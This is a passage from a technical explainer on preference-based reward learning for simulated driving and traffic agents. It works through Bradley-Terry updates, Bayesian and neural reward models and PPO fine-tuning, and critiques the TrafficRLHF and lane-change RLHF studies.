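Biyik and colleagues tried this with their ten participants, who each answered 150 questions about driving. The reward function had four features: distance to the nearest lane, speed, heading and distance to the one other car, which followed a fixed path. The researchers judged that the learned reward produced safe and sensible driving after about 70 answers. At the speed Tian and Goel measured for scenes with ten road users, 70 answers would take about six minutes.

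Most participants ended up with very similar reward functions, but two differed on avoiding collisions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The other regarded some collisions as near misses and thought they could be acceptable if they let the car keep its speed. This judgement may reflect what the participant saw on the screen as much as what they valued. The learned weights were also less certain for these two than for the others.

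The rest may be similar partly because of the instruction to drive safely and efficiently. The same ten people also judged a robot throwing an object at two baskets, and could choose either as the target. Their preferences in that task fell into four groups.

The study needed encouragingly few answers, but its task was much easier than training traffic agents because it had only four weights to learn and one car to control. A reward model for a busy junction would have to score many interacting road users, probably with a neural network of thousands of weights or more. The participants also answered only questions the program had selected, so the evidence that active querying beats random questions comes from simulated users.

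### Asking questions during a drive

An answer can be informative without changing what a car should do next. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) developed a method for querying experts during a drive, and only when the answer is likely to improve the next decision.

A car is stuck behind a slower one, with no free lane to its left, and can either slow down or overtake on the right. Suppose a patient user would score these options 10 and 4, a hurried user would score them 4 and 10, and the program assigns both types equal probability. If the program doesn't ask the user, either action has an average score of 7. If it asks and the user answers truthfully, the car can always choose the action that scores 10, so asking raises the average score by 3 points. The program checks whether this gain is above a threshold set by the researchers. If both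 types of user would want the car to slow down, asking would not raise the score.

The answer takes effect immediately because the researchers have already trained policies for a range of preferences, and the program only has to work out which of them suit the user. The program therefore can't learn a preference outside that range.

Myers and colleagues tested the new method against two alternatives with 22 people in a motorway simulator. Participants first stated their preferred speed and lane, then answered questions during five drives with each method. The average number of questions was 8.2 with the new method, 10.3 when questions were triggered by high uncertainty about the value of the program's best action, and 8.8 when they came at random moments. Among people who cared more about speed than about their lane, the car's average speed differed from the preferred speed by 7.9 percent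 with the new method, 14.7 percent with the uncertainty method and 11.3 percent with random timing.

The uncertainty method was a weak baseline, however. On average, 8.5 of its questions repeated the previous one. Although participants rated the new method higher on all five survey statements, its lead over the uncertainty method was statistically significant only for the one about asking at important moments.

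The method assumes that people answer immediately, which is a serious limitation for a car in city traffic. This would matter less for simulated traffic agents, since a simulator can pause while the rater thinks.

### Heart rate as an answer

*Optimizing Autonomous Driving for Safety* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2024) proposes collecting feedback without asking questions. A person would enter the CARLA simulator as a driver or pedestrian near a simulated self-driving car. A wristband would record their heart rate, skin conductance and temperature, and other sensors would track their gaze and use of the controls. A language model would then turn these signals into preferences. For example, if the person's heart rate rose sharply during a manoeuvre, the model would record a negative preference for that manoeuvre.

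Sun and colleagues built a simulation room and demonstrated GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, giving driving instructions in the CARLA driving simulator. In the examples, it decides how to overtake a car, tells a car how to back away from a building after a crash, and advises a human driver to stay in lane. They did not fit a reward model to physiological signals or train a policy on one, and they leave recruiting participants to future work.

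Sensors are used because people cannot realistically give a preference for every frame of a drive, but comparing whole clips also avoids this problem. Heart rate is also hard to interpret, because it can rise when the person makes a driving mistake or feels sick in the virtual-reality headset. A more basic objection is that real drivers sometimes cut in too closely, which makes other people's hearts beat faster. A reward function that penalised every such reaction would train traffic agents never to cut in that way.

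## How a judgement changes the reward function

An expert watches two merges, A and B, that start from the same situation, and picks B. Researchers then need a rule that turns this choice into a change in the reward function. The usual rule comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for estimating how good things are from head-to-head comparisons.

### From a choice to a probability

The same expert may answer the same question differently on another day, so the model predicts how likely she is to pick B. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from a version in which each item has a positive strength p, and B's chance of winning is its share of the total:

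P(B preferred to A) = p(B) / (p(A) + p(B))

Rewards can be negative but strengths cannot, so researchers set p = e^r, where r is the total reward of the rollout. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(B) gives

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

This is the logistic function of r(B) − r(A), and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it as the prevalent approach to learning from comparisons. The probability is 0.5 if the two rewards are equal, 0.73 if B's reward is higher by 1, and 0.95 if it is higher by 3. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

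Training fits the reward function to make the experts' recorded answers as probable as possible. The *loss* for one answer is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to that answer. The loss is 0.11 when P is 0.9 and 2.3 when P is 0.1. Training lowers the sum of these losses.

The simplest reward function to fit is a weighted sum of features, like most hand-written ones. The slope of −log P with respect to the difference in reward is −(1 − P), and the difference in reward changes with each weight in proportion to the difference in that feature. One step downhill on the loss is therefore

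new weights = old weights + η × (1 − P) × (features of the chosen rollout − features of the rejected one)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The factor 1 − P measures how surprising the answer was. If the model had already given B a probability of 0.99, the expert's choice would hardly change the weights.

### One merge, step by step

Suppose the reward function has three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1: progress, whether there was a near-miss, and the share of time the merging car braked hard. The designer starts by rewarding only progress. Merge A is quick but nearly hits the test car. Merge B leaves enough room but is slower and has more hard braking.

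| | Progress | Near-miss | Hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Merge B | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Merge C | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Starting weights | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights after the expert picks B over A | 0.89 | −0.55 | 0.11 |
| Weights after she also picks C over B | 0.89 | −0.55 | −0.04 |

With the starting weights, A's reward is 0.9 and B's is 0.7, so the model gives B a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.2) = 0.45. The expert picks B. At a learning rate of 1, each weight changes by 0.55 times the difference in its feature:

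- progress: 1 + 0.55 × (0.7 − 0.9) = 0.89
- near-miss: 0 + 0.55 × (0 − 1) = −0.55
- hard braking: 0 + 0.55 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.11

A's reward is now 0.27 and B's is 0.67, which raises B's probability to 0.60. The near-miss weight probably reflects what the expert had in mind, but the hard-braking weight became positive only because the better merge happened to include more hard braking.

Comparing B with merge C can correct this, because C differs from B only in having less hard braking. The model gives B a 0.51 probability of being preferred to C, but the expert picks C. The hard-braking weight becomes 0.11 + 0.51 × (0.1 − 0.4) = −0.04, while the weights for progress and near-misses stay the same. B's probability of beating A falls only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.59.

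In practice, the training program goes through the answers many times. If it used the first answer alone, every step would lower the progress weight, because B made less progress than A. After about 170 steps the weight would drop below zero, and the reward function would penalise the car for making progress. Collecting varied comparisons and penalising large weights both help to prevent this. Christiano and colleagues adjusted such a penalty until the loss on answers kept out of training was 1.1 to 1.5 times the loss on the training answers.

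They counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip, which in the merge example would shrink the first step from 0.55 to 0.05 times the feature differences. They left out pairs that the rater could not compare. They also assumed that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time, since people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. If the model gives one clip a 0.999 probability of being preferred and the rater picks the other by mistake, this assumption reduces the amount added to the loss from 6.9 to 3.0.

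### Only differences count

Adding 10 to the reward of every rollout changes none of the probabilities, because the 10 cancels out in r(B) − r(A). In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues remove this ambiguity in the rewards by setting the reward of one arbitrary rollout to zero. Christiano and colleagues shift the rewards so that they average zero.

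The constant added to the reward at each step doesn't matter if every rollout lasts eight seconds, but it can matter a lot if a collision ends the rollout early. If ordinary driving gets −0.1 at each step, a full drive of 80 steps scores −8 and a crash after ten steps scores about −1, so the policy does better by crashing. If ordinary driving gets +0.1 instead, the policy does better by staying on the road. Comparisons between clips of equal length fit both versions equally well. Christiano and colleagues gave all their training runs a fixed length, although they did so because an early ending would have revealed information about the task.

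The scale of the weights is ambiguous too. Doubling all the weights after the first answer would leave B ahead of A but raise B's probability from 0.60 to 0.69. Large weights can therefore mean that an expert has strong preferences or just that she answers consistently. Biyik and colleagues limit the overall size of the weights for this reason. The scale matters when researchers combine the learned reward with another term, such as a hand-written collision penalty, because it determines which one dominates.

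Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study this kind of ambiguity in general in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). If two reward functions rank all rollouts in the same order, no amount of comparison data can show which is right. This is harmless as long as both lead to the same best policy. For example, a reward function might give a car one point for pulling level with a gap and take the point away when the car moves on, so the total for a finished merge stays the same. The general form of this adjustment, *potential shaping*, never changes which policy is best.

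### Which feature gets the credit

The undeserved credit for hard braking is more serious because it changes which policy is best. This kind of error happens whenever two features tend to occur together in the clips.

Collecting more answers of the same kind does not solve this. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested it on three simulated robot tasks. They wrote a true reward function for each task, had a program use it to answer 52,326 comparisons, and fitted a neural network to the answers. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

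| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon almost always approached the mouth from the front, so in the training clips a spoon closer to the mouth was also closer to the back of the head. The network learned to reward closeness to the back of the head. It correctly scored feeding above spilling, but it gave an even higher score to a spoon behind the person's head. A similar mistake could occur in traffic. If all the clips show gaps of 5 to 30 metres and experts prefer the larger ones, the reward model may learn that a larger gap is always better. It would then score a car that never leaves the slip road highest, because that car has the most room.

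In the reaching task, Tien and colleagues got much better results when they removed features that had no effect on the true reward, such as the angles of the robot's joints. This is a reason to keep the list of features short. But they also found that leaving out features that do matter can make the learned reward worse. In the merge, if a designer removes hard braking from the list, it can't get false credit, but the model also can't learn that passengers and following drivers dislike it.

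It is safer to choose clips that separate the features, as merge C did, or to ask the expert which feature decided her answer, as Basu and colleagues did.

### Which moment and which agent

A rollout's total reward is the sum of the rewards at its steps, and an expert's comparison of two rollouts constrains only their totals. Suppose rollout A should score 2 points less than rollout B because of a near-miss at second three. A reward model could subtract 2 points at that moment, 0.025 points at each of the 80 steps, or 2 points a second earlier, when the car began to change lanes. All three fit the expert's answer equally well.

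Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that this causes problems because most methods fit the reward on whole clips but use it to score single steps. Where the reward model put the penalty would not matter if it gave the right total for every possible rollout, but it has to generalise from the clips that people judged. If it penalised the lane change in those clips, it may also penalise a safe lane change later.

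Taranovic and colleagues fit a function that scores a whole segment rather than single steps, then make every action in a high-scoring segment more probable. In simulated robot tasks, their method did better than existing ones. Its drawback is that a poor action in an otherwise good segment is reinforced as much as the rest.

Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, divide the credit up instead. They train a second network to predict what happens next, estimate which moments matter most for its predictions, and push the reward model to give those moments a larger share of the total reward. This made learning faster and produced better policies in robot walking and object-handling tasks. The method assumes that the moments that matter for prediction also matter to the rater. That seems reasonable for a near-miss, but less so for a driver's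 slight hesitation, which may hardly affect what happens next.

Shorter clips also make it easier to tell which moment a judgement is about. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used comparisons of complete runs and suggests that its results were noisier because it was unclear which parts of a run explained the preference. But Christiano and colleagues found that raters needed some time to understand what was going on, and that single frames worked much worse than clips. Longer clips gave the model more information per comparison but less per frame, and the team settled on one to two seconds. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested segments of 1 to 20 steps with preferences generated by a program, and in one such test found no significant link between length and performance. For a merge, two seconds may be enough to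 judge a swerve, but not to see whether the car found a gap.

Cutting a clip short can also make the sum of rewards a poor match for a rater's preference. Suppose two merging cars are compared after four seconds. The first has covered more ground but has no gap beside it and will have to stop. The second has covered less ground but is level with a good gap. The first has earned 0.6 for progress and can earn nothing more, while the second has earned 0.5 and can still earn 0.4. The first car has the higher total so far, but a rater who can anticipate what happens next will probably prefer the second.

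*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* therefore tests a model based on *regret*, which is how far a segment falls short of the best possible total. If the best possible total is 0.9, the first car's regret is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the second car's is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* accepts that regret predicts people's choices between segments better than summed reward does. But calculating regret requires an estimate of the best possible driving from every situation, which is what the training is supposed to find.

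In traffic scenes, the reward is also summed over agents. If one reward function scores every agent, the update adjusts the weights for every difference between two scenes, including those the expert never noticed. For example, if she picks B because of the merging car, but a van 200 metres away also drove faster in B, the weight on speed goes up.

In a scene with 80 road users, nearly all will move differently between two rollouts, because the policy draws their actions at random. These random differences cancel out slowly, over many comparisons. If only one agent affects the expert's answer and the other 79 vary by similar amounts, estimating a weight takes roughly 80 times as many comparisons as with that agent alone.

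Even when the expert looks at the right cars, her answer does not show who was at fault. A near-miss involves two cars, so the feature is 1 for both the driver who cut in and the one who had to brake. Penalising both would teach following cars to leave very large gaps. Researchers could ask the expert which agent decided her answer, or change only one agent's behaviour and rerun the scene. The methods of Taranovic and colleagues and of Verma and Metcalf do not help here because they divide credit over time rather than between road users.

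### Keeping several reward functions in play

The update in the merge example produces a single set of weights, with no indication of how certain they are. The Bayesian version keeps a probability for every possible set of weights and adjusts these probabilities after each answer:

new probability of the weights ∝ old probability × probability of the answer under those weights

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The table shows what happens to three candidate reward functions that start out equally likely.

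| Weights (progress, near-miss, hard braking) | At the start | After B beats A | After C beats B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only progress matters: (1, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Near-misses are bad: (1, −1, 0) | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Hard braking is good: (1, 0, 5) | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

After the first answer, a dislike of near-misses and a liking for hard braking are equally plausible, since both give B a probability of 0.69. The single set of weights from the earlier calculation did not show this uncertainty. The choice of C over B is then strong evidence against a liking for hard braking.

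Real weights can take any value, so a program cannot list all the possibilities. Biyik and colleagues represent them with 1,000 random samples, drawn so that more probable weights appear more often, and use the average as their estimate. Keeping track of what is still uncertain lets the program choose useful questions and detect when a person's answers do not fit together well. The method requires extra computing and a reward function simple enough to sample, such as the four-feature one in their driving study.

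Another limitation of a weighted sum of features is that if some of a feature is good, more of it is always better. A reward that adds a fixed amount for each metre of gap favours either the smallest possible gap or the largest, but experts usually want something in between. Designers can add a feature such as "distance from a 20-metre gap", but then they have to know the right gap in advance.

### Gaussian processes and neural networks

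A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions, so the reward can rise and then fall as the gap grows. It assumes that rollouts with similar features have similar rewards. A common measure of similarity is e^(−θd²), where d is the distance between two rollouts' features and θ sets how quickly the similarity fades. With θ = 10, rollouts 0.1 apart have a similarity of 0.90, and rollouts 0.5 apart have one of 0.08. An answer about one merge therefore affects the estimates for similar merges and leaves the rest uncertain.

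Bıyık and colleagues tested this with ten people who taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each participant gave eight targets different scores, which the robot did not know, and then compared pairs of shots. A weighted sum of shot speed and angle is always highest at the extremes, so its best shot could never be at a target in the middle. After 15 answers, the Gaussian process predicted 74 percent of the participants' choices in new comparisons, and the weighted sum predicted 62 percent. The test set was small, at five comparisons per person, but participants also rated the Gaussian process's final shots higher, at 6.9 out of 9 compared with 3.4 for the weighted sum.

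The researchers also ran a driving simulation in which a program answered the questions. When the true reward was a weighted sum, the simpler model learned faster, though the Gaussian process caught up. When the true reward was curved, the Gaussian process did better. But it requires heavy computation as the number of features grows, and someone still has to design those features. It could suit a single merging car that a designer can describe with four or five numbers, but probably not a busy junction.

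A *neural reward model* does not need a list of features. Christiano and colleagues gave a network the raw observations and actions, summed its outputs over each clip, and trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss. They trained three of these networks, each on a different random sample of the answers, and averaged their scores. Disagreement between the networks is a rough measure of uncertainty.

In one of their demonstrations, the researchers taught a car in the Atari racing game Enduro to drive alongside other cars, which players normally try to overtake. After the researchers had made about 1,300 comparisons themselves, the car stayed almost exactly level with moving cars for much of the game, but it had trouble when the background changed. A reward function that used only the distance to the other cars would not have had this problem.

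Christiano and colleagues needed 700 comparisons to nearly match the true reward on simulated robot tasks, and used 5,500 on Atari games with mixed results. Mini-golf took only 15 answers and Biyik and colleagues' simple driving task about 70, but those tasks were easier. TrafficRLHF uses a neural network because it can detect hesitation or an odd steering movement that nobody thought to define. But a neural network is harder to inspect than a weighted sum, and it can reward many more irrelevant details.

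### Predicting choices about real traffic

In *HPTP*, Rahimi and Alahi (2024) compared hand-made features with learned ones on recorded traffic scenes. They studied trajectory prediction, in which a model proposes several paths that a car might take next, so the study involved no closed-loop driving. They collected about 1,500 scenes in which the best path from at least one of two prediction models ended more than 5 metres from where the car really went. Annotators saw ten paths from each model and chose the set that was more diverse while still following the rules of the road. Each choice took 20 seconds on average.

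Rahimi and Alahi then fitted three reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss:

| Reward model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Small network with 44 hand-made features | 78.5% |
| Network that learned its own features | 69% |
| Network with both | 80% |

The paper attributes the poor result of the learned features to the small amount of data, which is consistent with Christiano and colleagues having used far more answers. Adding the learned features to the hand-made ones raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, from 78.5 to 80 percent. The paper does not say whether this accuracy was measured on choices kept out of training. If it was measured on a test set of, say, 300 choices, sampling error alone would be more than 2 points for each model, so the gain would mean little. The paper also does not report how many annotators took part or how often they agreed. If two people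 agree on only 80 percent of pairs, a model that predicts 80 percent of choices correctly is about as good as one could expect.

The hand-made features rely on information that is not always available, since two of the four measure each path's distance from the one the car really took. This distance can be calculated for a scene from a driving log, but not for an invented emergency. Even in a logged scene, these features can count against reasonable driving that differs from the log. The 69 percent from the network without these features may be a better guide to how well such a model would judge new traffic.

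Rahimi and Alahi also used a reward model to fine-tune one of the prediction models. On the difficult scenes, the final error of its best path fell from 9.28 to 8.63 metres, and its paths left the road by slightly less. Across all the validation scenes, the final error stayed at 1.68 metres. If the reward model included the distance from the recorded path, the improvement may have come more from the recordings than from the annotators. The annotators had chosen the more diverse sets of paths, but the results do not show whether fine-tuning made the paths more diverse.

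## Training agents on a learned reward

A reward model only scores driving, so the agents must still be trained to drive in ways that score highly. This training can fail even when the scores are sensible. Two early studies covered the whole process, from collecting people's labels to changing how agents drive. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023) developed TrafficRLHF, which trains all the vehicles in a scene and adds the learned reward to the traffic model's original training objective. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Lane Changing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained one car to change lanes in a conservative or an aggressive style, replacing their original reward with the learned one.

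### TrafficRLHF: from five rollouts to a reward model

Cao and colleagues took 500 scenes from nuScenes, a dataset with 5.5 hours of recorded driving from two cities. The traffic model CTG produced five rollouts for each scene. CTG is a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until plausible trajectories remain. Users can steer it with *guidance*, which nudges the trajectories towards a goal such as keeping to a speed limit. For the labelled rollouts, the goal was to avoid collisions.

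Raters watched videos of the five rollouts and picked the most realistic one, or said that none was realistic. Anyone with driving experience could be a rater after a short introduction to the interface. Picking one rollout gave four comparisons, one against each of the others. If a rater rejected all five, the researchers counted the driving log as preferred to every rollout, which gave five comparisons. The 500 answers could therefore provide between 2,000 and 2,500 comparisons.

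Raters never compared the log with the rollouts, so it is an assumption that they would prefer the log. The assumption is probably safe when a rater has just called all five rollouts unrealistic, but people do not always prefer recorded driving. *DriveCritic* (2025) collected human judgements of pairs of trajectories for a self-driving car. People chose the human trajectory 92 percent of the time when the pair involved a trade-off between lane position and progress, but 60 percent of the time when the two differed only in progress.

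Using the log as the winner also gives the reward model a shortcut. Recorded positions may contain small measurement errors that simulated ones lack, and the model can learn to reward those errors instead of realistic driving. Cao and colleagues do not report how often raters rejected all five rollouts, so it is unclear how much of the reward came from raters' choices and how much from differences between recorded and simulated traffic.

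The reward model reused CTG's *encoder*, the part of the network that turns the map and recent movements into a compact description of the scene. The researchers added a few layers that output a reward, averaged this reward over the whole sequence, and trained the model with the Bradley-Terry loss. With averaging, adding a constant to the reward at every step cannot favour longer or shorter rollouts. But a brief mistake counts for less in a long rollout. A near-miss that lowers the average by 0.1 in a two-second clip lowers it by only 0.02 in a ten-second rollout.

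The researchers set aside 100 of the 500 labelled examples to test the reward model. As they added training examples, its accuracy levelled off quickly but then became more variable. This variability is worrying because more labels should normally make a reward model steadier. The researchers suspected overfitting, because nuScenes has only 850 scenes, and chose the model trained on 200 examples. Some of the variation may also come from the small test set. If a model's true accuracy is 80 percent, its measured accuracy on 100 independent examples has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

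### How PPO changes the policy

Both studies train the policy with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO makes actions more probable if they led to higher scores than expected, but its objective gives no added benefit for changing the policy beyond a certain limit in one round.

Suppose the merging car slows down with probability 0.3 and speeds up with probability 0.7. The policy drives many rollouts from this state and the reward model scores them. Rollouts in which the car slows down earn 0.9 on average, and those in which it speeds up earn 0.4. A second network, the *critic*, learns to predict the average score from the state alone:

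V = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55

The *advantage* of an action is the difference between the score expected after that action, Q, and the critic's prediction:

A = Q − V

Slowing down has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35, and speeding up has an advantage of 0.4 − 0.55 = −0.15. Both actions earned a positive score, but only slowing down scored above the usual 0.55, so training should make the car slow down more often.

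The simplest method adjusts the network to increase log π × A, averaged over the recorded actions, where π is the probability that the policy gives to each action. The size of the adjustment is a problem. If it is too small, learning is slow. If it is too large, the policy starts to drive so differently that the recorded rollouts are no longer a good guide to its behaviour. PPO therefore keeps track of the ratio ρ between an action's new and old probabilities, and maximises

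min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. Wang and colleagues set ε to 0.2. For slowing down, the calculation looks like this:

| New probability of slowing down | Ratio ρ | ρA | Value PPO uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.33 | 1.1 | 0.385 | 0.385 |
| 0.36 | 1.2 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
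| 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.525 | 0.42 |

Raising the probability above 0.36 brings no further gain from these rollouts. For speeding up, the gain stops once the ratio falls to 0.8. But if an update makes speeding up more probable, the minimum in the formula selects the unclipped value, so the penalty keeps growing with the probability and pushes later updates to correct the mistake.

The updated policy then generates new rollouts, and the process repeats. Clipping applies to each round separately, so it does not keep the policy close to its starting point. If the probability of slowing down started at 0.3 and rose by 20 percent in each of five rounds, it would reach about 0.75. Staying near the reference model requires another constraint. *AXE* (2026), a technical report on a self-driving challenge entry, combines PPO with a penalty on the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the new policy's probabilities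 differ from the reference model's. The entry also freezes the original network's 48.3 million parameters and trains only 0.54 million added ones, plus a critic.

PPO needs the probability of each action, but a diffusion model does not directly output a probability for a finished trajectory. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, solve this problem for a self-driving car's planner by treating each noise-removal step as an action and giving the reward after the last step. Cao and colleagues used a modified version of PPO from an existing software library and trained for 70 passes, but their result is hard to reproduce because they do not explain how they obtained the probabilities for CTG.

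### What changed in the traffic

TrafficRLHF combines the two objectives as

new objective = original loss + α × human term

The original loss trains the traffic model on recorded driving, and α sets how much the raters' preferences count. Cao and colleagues set α for three traffic models, using 0.1 for CTG, 0.3 for TrafficGen and 0.5 for BITS. Their formula adds the loss to the reward, but the loss should be small and the reward large, so one of them must change sign in practice. Their results list a "reward cost" for which lower is better.

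They tested the models on 100 scenes not used for training. Each rollout lasted ten seconds, and every vehicle replanned twice a second. The *failure rate* is the average share of agents in a scene that collide or leave the road. The *realism deviation* compares histograms of forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) with those of real drivers. It measures how much of each histogram would have to move, and how far, to match the recorded one. Lower is better for both, unlike Waymo's realism score. The table shows CTG's results under five kinds of guidance.

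| Guidance | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Realism deviation before | Realism deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 0.271 | 0.054 | 0.569 | 0.376 |
| No off-road driving | 0.455 | 0.214 | 0.501 | 0.392 |
| Target speed | 0.179 | 0.156 | 0.855 | 0.732 |
| Speed limit | 0.165 | 0.152 | 0.359 | 0.361 |
| Goal waypoint | 0.387 | 0.341 | 0.564 | 0.734 |

The best-known result is the 80 percent fall in failures in the first row. It is too large to be explained by the choice of 100 test scenes, but it comes from the same kind of guidance that produced the labelled rollouts, so the reward model was scoring traffic similar to what it was trained on. Failures fell by 53 percent under off-road guidance and by 8 to 13 percent under the other three. Cao and colleagues report no margins of error, and a difference as small as that between 0.165 and 0.152 could easily be chance.

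CTG's failure rates before fine-tuning are also strange, because they were higher when it was guided to avoid collisions than when it was guided to keep to a speed limit. This may be because vehicles left the road to avoid each other, but the published failure rate does not separate collisions from road departures.

In the last row, the agents had to reach a given point, and their realism deviation got 30 percent worse. Cao and colleagues suggest that guidance about positions and speeds outweighs the learned reward. That would explain why realism didn't improve, but it should have stayed roughly the same. The explanation also doesn't fit the target-speed row, where realism improved. The guidance and the reward may instead have conflicted, for example if reaching the waypoint on time required harder acceleration than the raters liked.

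The researchers then used the same reward model, trained on judgements of CTG's rollouts, to fine-tune the other two traffic models. BITS uses one network to pick a place for each vehicle to go and another to work out how to get there, and the researchers retrained only the first. The failure rate fell from 0.314 to 0.23 for BITS and from 0.39 to 0.22 for TrafficGen. These gains are smaller than CTG's but arguably more important, because labels are expensive and a reward model that works for several simulators doesn't need new labels for each one.

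A reward model built on TrafficGen's own encoder, still trained on judgements of CTG's rollouts, reduced TrafficGen's failure rate further, to 0.12. For BITS, the same reward model was slightly worse than the CTG-based one, with a failure rate of 0.25 compared with 0.23. Cao and colleagues suggest that a reward model works best when it represents traffic similarly to the model it trains. One risk is that if the shared encoder cannot distinguish a hesitant merge from a smooth one, the reward model cannot either.

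The paper also reports a test in which new judgements of rollouts from BITS and TrafficGen lowered failures to 0.21 and 0.18. However, its conclusion mentions labelling those models' rollouts as future work, so it is unclear how extensive this test was.

### Did people prefer the new traffic?

CTG's reward cost fell from 13.21 to 3.7 after fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues present this as a measure of human preference, but the same reward model trained the agents and calculated the score. The fall shows that PPO optimised the reward, and it would have happened even if the reward model had not matched the raters' judgements at all.

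The obvious test is to show people pairs of rollouts, one from before fine-tuning and one from after, without revealing which is which, but Cao and colleagues do not report doing this. Research of this kind often lacks tests with people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had validated fewer than half of the proposed preference-learning algorithms with people other than themselves.

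The experiments also lack a comparison with a hand-written reward. The largest measured gains are in collisions and road departures, which a programmer can detect with a few lines of code. A simple penalty for both might have reduced the failure rate just as much, without any raters. The smoother acceleration under most kinds of guidance is better evidence that the labels contributed something, but a fair test would still need a copy of CTG trained for another 70 passes without the human term.

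### The lane-change study

Wang and colleagues trained a single self-driving car in SUMO rather than traffic agents as such. The car chose whether to change lane to the left or right, stay in its lane, speed up or slow down. It observed its own movement, the nearest vehicle ahead in its lane and in each neighbouring lane, and the number and average speed of the vehicles in every lane. It had no direct information about a vehicle approaching from behind in the lane it was about to enter.

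They first trained the policy by plain reinforcement learning. The written reward was −10 for a collision, −1 for each lane change, and up to 1 per step for driving close to the speed limit. The trained car then produced 6,000 sets of trajectory segments, each lasting five or eight seconds. People who favoured either a conservative or an aggressive driving style compared the segments in pairs and could skip any pair they found hard to judge.

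Wang and colleagues fitted a separate reward model for each style, using a small network that reads a sequence step by step and classifies it as preferred or not preferred. They then continued training the policy with PPO, replacing all three terms of the written reward with the learned one. To preserve the policy's existing driving skills, they froze all but the last two layers of the network that processes its observations.

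The researchers ran each finished policy 1,000 times in two settings and counted the lane changes that began within 40 metres of the vehicle ahead. In one setting, a stationary vehicle blocked the car's lane on a city road. In the other, the car drove on a fast road among slower vehicles that never changed lane.

| Setting | Aggressive policy: change in the number within 40 m | Conservative policy: change in the number beyond 40 m |
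|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | +49.1% | +6.7% |
| Moving traffic | +27.4% | +35.5% |

All the changes are relative to the original policy and in the expected direction. The 6.7 percent change may be small because the original policy had little room to improve. If it already made 90 percent of its lane changes beyond 40 metres, that share could rise by at most 11 percent.

The 40-metre threshold came from the labels. Aggressive raters preferred lane changes within 40 metres in more than 85 percent of cases, and conservative raters preferred those beyond 40 metres in more than 90 percent. The test therefore checks whether the policy learned the most obvious pattern in the raters' answers. This is a useful check of the training process, but it does not show that the lane changes looked human, because a policy trained on a hand-written reward for changing lane at a chosen distance could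 also have passed.

A fixed distance is also a crude measure of driving style. A car driving at 70 km/h reaches a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead in about two seconds. On the fast road, the other vehicles drove at up to 72 km/h. A car 40 metres behind a vehicle at that speed would close the gap in three seconds at 120 km/h, but would take 18 seconds at 80 km/h. Changing lane at 39 metres is aggressive when the gap would close in two seconds and quite relaxed when it would take 18.

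The most serious weakness is that the reward model had few examples from which to learn that crashes are bad. Wang and colleagues observed that raters tended to avoid labelling clips with abnormal lane changes or potential collisions, and the researchers had removed the −10 penalty that would have made up for this. The frozen layers may have preserved some caution, and SUMO's car-following rule helped prevent the car from running into the vehicle ahead, but neither protects against moving into the path of a car in the next lane. The published results give no collision rate for any policy, so readers cannot tell whether the aggressive one became dangerous.

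### Adding the learned reward or replacing the old one

Suppose a reward model trained on aggressive raters' answers gives a tight merge 0.8 and a roomy merge 0.3, and ignores collisions because it saw hardly any. If it replaces the written reward, the tight merge is always better, however often it ends in a crash. If the researchers keep a collision penalty of 10 and add the learned reward to it, the tight merge is better only while its additional crash risk is below

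(0.8 − 0.3) / 10 = 5 percent

Multiplying the learned reward by 0.1 lowers the limit to 0.5 percent. The weight α therefore determines how much danger an agent will accept to follow the style the raters prefer. Cao and colleagues used a different α for each traffic model but did not test how much their results depended on it.

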